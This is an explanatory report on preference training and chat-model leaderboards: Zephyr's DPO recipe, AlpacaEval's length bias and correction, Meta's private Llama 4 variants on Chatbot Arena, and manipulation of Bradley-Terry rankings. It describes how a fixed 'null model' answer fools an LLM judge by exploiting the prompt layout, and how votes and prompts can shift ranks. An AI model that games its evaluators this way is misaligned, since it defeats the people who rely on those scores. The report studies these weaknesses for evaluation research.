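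The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by a variety of models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one. They picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, instead of always using the worst, because they wanted more variety and harder comparisons.

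GPT-4's ratings partly predict what people like. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model trained on these ratings alone, which agreed with people about two-thirds of the time on several sets of human preferences. That is a little better than Meta's reward models did on Meta's own data, though the comparisons were different.

The last stage was three passes of DPO with $\beta=0.1$. The table gives scores from the Zephyr paper. The AlpacaEval column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Alpaca was trained to imitate.

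| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | 6.84 | – |
| Vicuna | 33B | 7.12 | 89.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Xwin-LM | 70B | – | 95.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | unknown | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench and came close to it on AlpacaEval, but it scored lower on MMLU, which tests knowledge (61.4 against 69.8). Its MT-Bench answers on math and coding were also much worse than those of closed models. Zephyr led Llama 2-Chat by more than 12 points on TruthfulQA, but users of the Open LLM Leaderboard later found TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback, so that lead is hard to trust.

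Tunstall and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the recipe, with one pass of DPO instead of three.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model did not properly learn the chat format and kept printing the markers between speakers' turns. Training the model to imitate the answers GPT-4 preferred made it worse, while DPO, which also used the rejected answers, raised its MT-Bench score. The paper describes the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval it was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score. The model reached the higher AlpacaEval score in the first table only with the longer training.

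That longer training had odd effects, which are visible in the log that accompanies Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the model card published with the weights. On pairs kept out of training, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell from about −259 to −340, as intended. But the average for the answers GPT-4 had preferred also fell, from about −254 to −299, so Zephyr became far less likely to write them. The DPO loss permits this, and the probability must have gone to other answers that GPT-4 had never rated.

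The loss on those pairs also got worse, ending at 0.75, above the 0.69 of a model with no DPO training. Zephyr still ranked about 78% of the pairs correctly, but it now misranked the rest with high confidence. Even so, it had the highest MT-Bench score of the versions the team tried. The Zephyr paper doesn't establish whether the loss on new pairs is a poor guide to a chat model's quality or MT-Bench rewards something other than what GPT-4's ratings measured.

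### A better score and a less safe model

In the model card, Hugging Face reports that Zephyr became more helpful and scored higher on MT-Bench after the team removed the "in-built alignment" from the training data. It warns that this also makes Zephyr likely to produce problematic text when asked. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, another version of the card, adds that people should use the model only for education and research, although its MIT license allows almost any use.

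The team traded safety for rank by choosing a change to the training data that raised the score but made harmful output more likely. The benchmarks gave it no reason to choose otherwise. MT-Bench tests skills such as writing, reasoning and coding, so a model gains nothing by knowing when to refuse, and loses points if it refuses or hedges needlessly. AlpacaEval also does not measure the harm a model could cause, according to its documentation.

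The size of the trade is unknown, because the card gives no scores from before the change and no measurement of harmful output. Some of what the team removed was probably useless, like the disclaimer about personal experience in reply to a question about a car. A more careful filter might have removed only the pointless refusals, but the team did not try to do this. Tunstall and colleagues state that they were concerned with helpfulness and did not consider safety, partly because suitable training data for safety is harder to generate.

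Their paper includes a few replies to harmful requests. When asked for a scam text message, the SFT version wrote one that requested the victim's bank details. The DPO version wrote one too, but added a note that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The researchers thought adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO stage would probably make the model safer. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat on such examples, but this also made it refuse many harmless questions.

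### How AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval began as a quick test for people developing models like Alpaca, and became a public leaderboard. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into the Alpaca demo. The tested model answers each one, and a judge compares its answer with a fixed reference model's. The judge sees the two answers in random order.

In version 2.0, the judge and the reference model are both GPT-4 Turbo, specifically the version called gpt-4-1106-preview. The judge outputs a probability $f(z_m,z_b,x)$ that the tested model's answer $z_m$ to instruction $x$ is better than the reference answer $z_b$. The win rate is the average over all the instructions:

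$$\text{win rate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m,z_b,x)\big]$$

If the judge assigns an 80% probability that the tested model won on one instruction and 40% on another, the model's win rate across the two is 60%. The reference model scores 50% against itself. A full run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the opponent. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct wins 94.3% of comparisons against text-davinci-003 on the original AlpacaEval and 18.2% against GPT-4 Turbo on version 2.0. By late 2023, text-davinci-003 was so weak that good models' scores clustered near the top. In the Zephyr paper's results, Xwin-LM was level with GPT-4, and GPT-3.5-turbo was slightly behind Zephyr.

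### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4's ratings determined which answers Zephyr was trained to prefer, and GPT-4 then graded Zephyr on both chat benchmarks. If GPT-4's ratings favor a certain tone or layout for no good reason, DPO trains the model to produce it, which raises the model's benchmark scores. A high score then shows that the model learned GPT-4's preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that people would like its answers. Llama 2-Chat did not have this advantage, because Meta had trained it on human preferences.

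Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, noting that GPT-4 tends to favor models distilled from it and answers that are long but possibly wrong. AlpacaEval's leaderboard page had a similar warning.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) tests whether judges favor models trained on data from a related model. The judge and the data generator could be the same model, one could descend from the other, or both could belong to the same family. Judges favored the related student models across several benchmarks, and the paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously known ones. The first case, where the judge and the generator are the same model, applies to the main part of Zephyr's preference training.

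In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, however, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that three judge models from different companies ranked the same five models in the same order, even though one judge strongly favored its own answers. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave those answers 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. Both Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus still ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

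This is reassuring for comparisons between large models that differ clearly in quality, but less so for a case like Zephyr's, where a small model trained on one judge's ratings competes with models that weren't. Measuring how much of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2-Chat came from using the same judge in training and evaluation would require people, or a judge from an unrelated company, to compare the two models' answers.

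### Length bias and how to correct it

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that their judge liked long answers. They left this alone because people seemed to have the same taste. On the human judgments they had collected, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time, according to figures reproduced by Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. (This is a different Zheng from the one who led the MT-Bench paper.)

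A small bias like this is tolerable until developers start optimizing for the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. When Dubois and colleagues asked the model to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

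$$P(m\text{ preferred})=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ represents the tested model's general quality relative to the reference. The middle term is the effect of length, scaled by $\phi_{m,b}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a huge difference in length counts for only slightly more than a large one. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is ($\gamma_x$) and how much that difficulty affects each model ($\psi$).

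AlpacaEval computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over the instructions. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the other terms add up to 0, the judge prefers the tested model 65% of the time, and the corrected figure is 50%. Arena's style control applies the same principle to human votes.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. The correction also changed the leaderboard considerably. The table shows some models from March 2024, with the length of their answers relative to GPT-4 Turbo's.

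| Model | Relative length | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 76% | 26.5% | 36.6% | up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

Before the length correction, two models built on Mistral's weights outranked Claude 3 Opus. Dubois and colleagues found that the largest falls were among open-weight models trained on preferences, which they considered consistent with those models having exploited the length bias. Developers may not have intended this. If the model that supplies the training preferences favors long answers, a model trained on them will write long answers, and a judge with the same bias will score those answers higher.

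The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 would mean that both leaderboards ranked the models identically. This became the most quoted fact about AlpacaEval, but the evidence for an improvement is modest. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Agreement was already high before the correction, and even a correlation of 0.98 doesn't reliably show which of two closely matched models is better. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard", because its voters may also judge by surface features.

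The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut only a model's bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' short length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

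### A fixed answer that beat every model

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried a more extreme kind of cheating by submitting a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Text that only praised the model or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the vote. But the judge receives the question and both answers in a single prompt, and the researchers found a fixed text that made the judge misread the prompt's layout.

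| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (first answers, out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the text without using the benchmarks' own questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this. Length control raised the fixed answer's win rate, which was 76.9% before the correction, because the answer was short. The researchers tried keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt private and filtering out answers with improbable text, but neither defense was reliable.

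A person would give these answers no points. The experiment shows that a model judge can agree with people on ordinary answers, where researchers measure agreement, and still give high scores to answers designed to exploit it. It is not evidence that real models on the leaderboard had cheated, and anyone who read the submitted answers would have noticed the problem. The researchers warned, however, that a less obvious version might escape notice.

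### What has changed, and who still uses AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval made length control its default, but it addressed the fixed-answer problem with a label. The researchers asked to add their entry to the leaderboard in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), and a maintainer accepted it on October 23, 2024, on condition that its name include the word "adversarial". The label lets readers discount that entry, but it doesn't prevent another one from fooling the judge.

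Researchers can no longer use OpenAI's API to get new scores from the official version's original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would shut the model down on March 26, 2026, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* confirmed that it was gone from the API. The questions and stored reference answers still exist. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a guide to running the test with that popular toolkit, still lists the model as the default judge, and the toolkit does not support length control.

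Researchers have kept using the 805 questions anyway, mostly to compare variants of DPO. Ai2 reported AlpacaEval scores for Olmo 3 in late 2025, and papers from 2026 use the questions with various substitute judges. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each model's answers with those it gave before preference training. Both papers call the test AlpacaEval, but their win rates measure different things.

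Zephyr's circular arrangement is also still in use. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trains on UltraFeedback-style data and uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), GPT-4o is the teacher, the judge and one of the opponents. The paper discloses this and warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, and that the 0.98 correlation with Arena applied only to the original judge and reference.

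According to the same paper, the standard error that AlpacaEval prints for the length-controlled win rate, here at most 0.26 points, is misleadingly small. It covers only the fit of the regression and leaves out the uncertainty from having just 805 questions. The standard error for the uncorrected win rate was as high as 1.9 points.

Many reported improvements are smaller than that. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists results for ten ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, scored by the original judge. The paper's new method has a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, against 48.2% for ordinary DPO. Without length control, DPO leads by 47.5% to 44.8%. Some researchers have moved to Arena-Hard-v2, a newer test with harder prompts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it with its built-in length control and adds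 a second judge to check the first.

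## Llama 4 Maverick and the hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers could run AlpacaEval's judge themselves and tune a model to score well before publishing a result. Chatbot Arena's judges are visitors to a website, so developers can learn what they like only by showing them a model. Arena lets developers do this before release, under a codename. In April 2025, Meta announced a high Arena score for its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, but nobody could download the version that earned it. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had tested 27 variants on the site shortly before the release.

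### From codename to rank

Arena turns its visitors' blind votes into a Bradley-Terry score for each model, with a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025 it calculated the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing votes at random from the full set, refitting the scores, and repeating this many times to see how much the scores varied. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

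The prompts on Chatbot Arena reflect who visits the site. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, although a greeting gives them almost nothing to judge except tone. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

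LMSYS (2024) published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. A developer could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, and the model stayed on the site until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. LMSYS then removed the model and shared its rating and up to 20% of the votes with the developer alone. The public leaderboard could include only models that other people could download or use through a public service.

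### Second place, then 32nd

Meta released Maverick on April 5, 2025. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Meta rearranged the post-training recipe behind Llama 2-Chat, using a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning on answers the model generated as it trained, then a little DPO. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that heavier SFT and DPO had kept the model from exploring during reinforcement learning and hurt its reasoning, coding and math. Meta therefore used older Llama models to identify the easy SFT examples and discarded more than half of the data.

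The same announcement reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena. *Llama 4*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, explained, citing the wording of Meta's announcement, that the ranked model was a different one that Meta had not released.

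On April 8 the Arena team published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, along with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The team wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. The model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A Meta spokesperson quoted by AINews described the model as a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

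Arena then tested the model that people could download. The Decoder reported that by April 12 it ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It is less clear that Meta broke a rule than the outcry suggested. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's policy did not forbid testing customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But the policy restricted the public leaderboard to models others could use, and Arena listed this one anyway.

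Voters who did not know which model they were reading genuinely preferred the experimental version to nearly every other model on the site. Meta's error was to use that result to advertise a different model. If the two versions shared a base model, as Meta's description suggests, a change in post-training made a difference of about 30 places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the released model ranked 15th of 101 models at release on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is between the two versions' Arena ranks, although the index covers a different set of models.

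### The 27 variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena using data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so the team also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic groups.

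A model can be wrong about who made it, so these counts are approximate. The researchers also could not see how the private variants scored, so the audit shows that Meta was able to pick the best of 27, but not how it chose.

The researchers had a stake in the matter, since several work for Cohere, which had entered five open-weight models on Arena. The paper discloses this. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of those models, Aya Expanse, less often than closed models. The NeurIPS version of the paper, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its abstract.

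### How much luck adds to the best of 27

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ because each variant faces different voters and prompts. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that all 27 fall below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)^{27}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single one does. This equals one half when $\Phi(z)$ is about 0.975 and $z$ is about 1.95. The mean of the largest error is slightly higher, at 2.0, so if the developer reports only the highest-scoring variant, its score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

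To turn that into Arena points, take a model that wins about half of its $n$ votes. Its win rate has a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and near an even split each percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points. That gives:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{points}$$

| Equally good variants | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | After 2,000 | After 3,000 |
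|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 17 | 14 |

At the time, Arena listed a tested model once it had 2,000 votes in total, including those from before its release. With that many votes, the best of 27 variants would start with a score about 16 points too high. Sixteen points corresponds to only 2.3 extra wins per hundred votes, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

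The bias shrinks as new votes come in, because they are as likely to lower the model's score by chance as to raise it. If the leaderboard pools 2,000 test votes with 2,000 new ones, the bias falls from 16 points to 8, and it disappears if only the new votes count.

In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues put the gain far higher, at around 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that this figure came from drawing random numbers with an arbitrary spread. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry formula. Arena's own simulation, with identical variants, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table's figure of 14 is close to this, but slightly overstates the noise because it ignores ties.

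The second version of the paper simulates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them. It reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box still has the old figure of 100 points from 10. The gap between this 50 and Arena's 11 comes mostly from different assumptions. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and voting noise accounts for only 6 to 11. The rest must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants, but Arena's simulation treated the variants as identical.

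Singh and colleagues also tested the site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena that the two were copies. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the researchers had left them out. The paper's second version includes them, at roughly 21 points either way. With intervals that wide, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. Arena is right that the gap was noise, but a developer who publishes the higher score and withdraws the lower one is exploiting that noise.

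The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked good enough to release. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Luck is less likely to explain a gap that size, and even less likely to explain Maverick's fall of 30 places.

### When the better score is real

LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair answer if a higher Arena score means a better model in general, but Meta's experimental version suggests how that assumption can fail. Entering many variants and keeping the one voters like best applies Llama 2-Chat's rejection sampling to whole models instead of single responses, and carries the same risk of over-optimization.

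In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison (2025) found the response disappointing in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* because it did not address developers' freedom to test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. He asked for a note beside each top model showing how many variants its developer had tried and how they had scored. Even Arena's stated safeguard had failed in Maverick's case, because the published score belonged to a model that Meta had not released.

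The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. Since January 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, counting image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere entered at least some of these for the audit itself, so they do not show how many developers knew about the option earlier. The 2024 policy described testing "an unreleased model" and did not mention entering many at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to add that permission.

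### Who gets the battles

Each battle also gives a developer data. A company that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt the site sends to it, and private variants bring in more. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The table gives their totals by type of model. (The number of closed models is what remains of the 243, and the last column divides each share by the number of models.)

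| Type | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

LMArena objected to the claim in the paper's first version that open models had 8.8% of the data, because its own statistics from April 27, 2025 showed 40.9%. The lower figure excluded open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the second version, open-weight and fully open-source models together had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. On average, a closed model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one, a smaller imbalance than the comparison of two companies with 83 models suggests.

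Some of the imbalance comes from how often the site shows each model. In a single day, one Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles narrow the confidence interval around a model's Bradley-Terry score and give its developer more prompts, but they do not raise the score by themselves.

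Those prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures that differed only in their share of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

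| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena pointed out that no person had voted in this experiment, so it cannot show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. That is correct, but some gain is plausible, since training on a site's prompts should help with similar prompts. The model's MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers did not test it on real users' questions from anywhere else, so it may have adapted to Arena in particular or become better at answering people in general.

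Arena also retires models. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47. The 205 included 80% of closed models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. Retirement can distort a ranking when prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, the researchers shifted the prompts from one type to the other and retired one model halfway through, and the final order came out completely different. They did not estimate how much retirement had distorted the real leaderboard, where prompts shifted more slowly and many more models linked old results to new ones.

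### Style control

By the time of the Maverick episode, Arena already had a partial correction for voters' taste in presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it in August 2024, after users asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

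Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, either length or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. The fit estimates the weights $\gamma_k$ and the models' scores together from the votes. If the style terms add up to 0.2 in favor of A, A will win 55% of its votes against an equally good B. Without the correction, a model that always had this advantage would look about 35 points stronger than it is.

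Length mattered far more than the other features. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B rose. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B reached third. By August 2025, Arena was applying style control to ordinary chat by default.

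The original four features did not include emojis or a cheerful tone, both of which the experimental Maverick used heavily. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the correction to them in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They acknowledge that the correction rests on observed votes rather than an experiment, and that positive answers may also tend to be better. Similarly, a long answer may win because it is padded or because it is more complete, and the regression cannot always separate the two effects.

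### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) revised its policy on May 27, 2025. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would count as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly 10 variants could still have gained about 12 points from luck without any warning on the leaderboard. Since September 2025, LMArena has put a "preliminary" tag on every model that its developer tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants it tested.

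A stricter Arena rule now addresses what happened with Maverick. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, a developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena has adopted less of what Singh and colleagues recommended for private testing. The right-hand column comes from Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as of October 2026.

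| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results of anonymous tests to the developer privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
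| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can therefore still test many variants and release the one voters like best, and readers of the leaderboard cannot see how many it tried. The written confirmation ensures only that the released model is the variant that won. Arena could remove the element of luck by ranking every model only on votes cast after its release. It has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

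### Paying customers

In 2024 LMSYS described Chatbot Arena as funded only by gifts of money, cloud credits and access to models, with "no strings attached". In September 2025 LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and AI developers based on its users' feedback. In January 2026 LMArena announced that it had raised $150 million from investors, and later that month it renamed itself Arena.

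The Next Web (2026) reported that the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year by December 2025. The company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the rate had passed $100 million by the end of June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so these annual rates are not guaranteed income.

Arena now earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. None of the evidence here suggests that a customer has bought a better rank, and Arena's income depends on people trusting the leaderboard. But Arena also has a reason to keep large developers happy, and they value private testing with undisclosed results. The 2024 policy addressed conflicts of interest, but the current one does not mention funding.

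Outsiders could check the public rankings if they had all the votes. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena promised that from July 1 it would share 100% of the votes behind the leaderboard. In the current policy, it promises to share only "portions" of the data. Neither version covers the scores of variants that developers tested but never released.

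## Experiments that shift rankings built on votes

Arena has released only part of its votes, but researchers can still change some of that data, rerun the ranking and see which models move. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this in November with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models, and raised one model by 45 places. Some of their methods work without dishonest votes, because a model's place in a Bradley-Terry ranking depends partly on which other models are on the leaderboard.

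### Why a rank depends on the other models

In an election that uses the *Borda count*, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores put competitors in the same order as their Borda counts, provided that every pair is equally likely to meet. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a short proof for a leaderboard with the same number of votes, $s$, on every pair of models. At the best fit, the number of wins that the formula predicts for model $i$ equals the number it actually has:

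$$\text{wins}_i = s\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Suppose that each model also plays $s$ matches against itself and wins half of them. This adds the same amount to every total, and the sum now runs over the same list of opponents for every model. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, one model has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by total wins, which is the Borda count.

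For example, take three models with 100 votes on each pair:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 55 to 45 |
| A against C | A wins 60 to 40 |
| B against C | C wins 60 to 40 |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, B leads by 35 points on Arena's scale. When C joins, A has 105 wins, C has 100 and B has 95. The new fit puts A 23 points above B and predicts that A will win 53% of the votes between them, although those votes haven't changed and A still wins only 45% of them.

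Adding model C to a leaderboard can move model A above model B even if C loses to both, as long as C loses to A by a large enough margin and does better against B. If votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, enough of them would give A and B the same order with or without C. Real votes don't follow it exactly because people have different tastes and ask about different things.

Hays and colleagues note that the proof may fail if some pairs of models have more votes than others. Arena reweights its votes to correct for this, so its ranking should behave much like a Borda count. Style control and other corrections make the resemblance less exact.

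The theorem also applies to reward models, which use the same formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on a public dataset in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested it on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. It scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Meta had avoided mixing the two kinds of vote by training separate reward models for Llama 2-Chat.

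### Votes, prompts and added models

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether a chatbot leaderboard has the known weaknesses of elections that use the Borda count. For each of the 55 models, they used three methods to look for the highest rank they could give it.

| What they changed | Limit | Largest rise | Models that rose more than 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, calculating the effect of each one | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 |
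| Votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 |
| Prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places | – |
| Added models | 10 copies | 15 places | – |
| Added models, then prompts | Both limits | 45 places | 9 |

A dishonest voter can help a model even in battles where it does not appear, by voting against its close competitors. Raising a model two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the dataset. The voter has to work out which models wrote the answers, which is easier for open-weight models because anyone can run them and calculate how likely each one was to produce a given text. The researchers guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for nearly all of the seven open-weight models they tried and 40–50% of the time for three GPT models, compared with 25% expected by chance.

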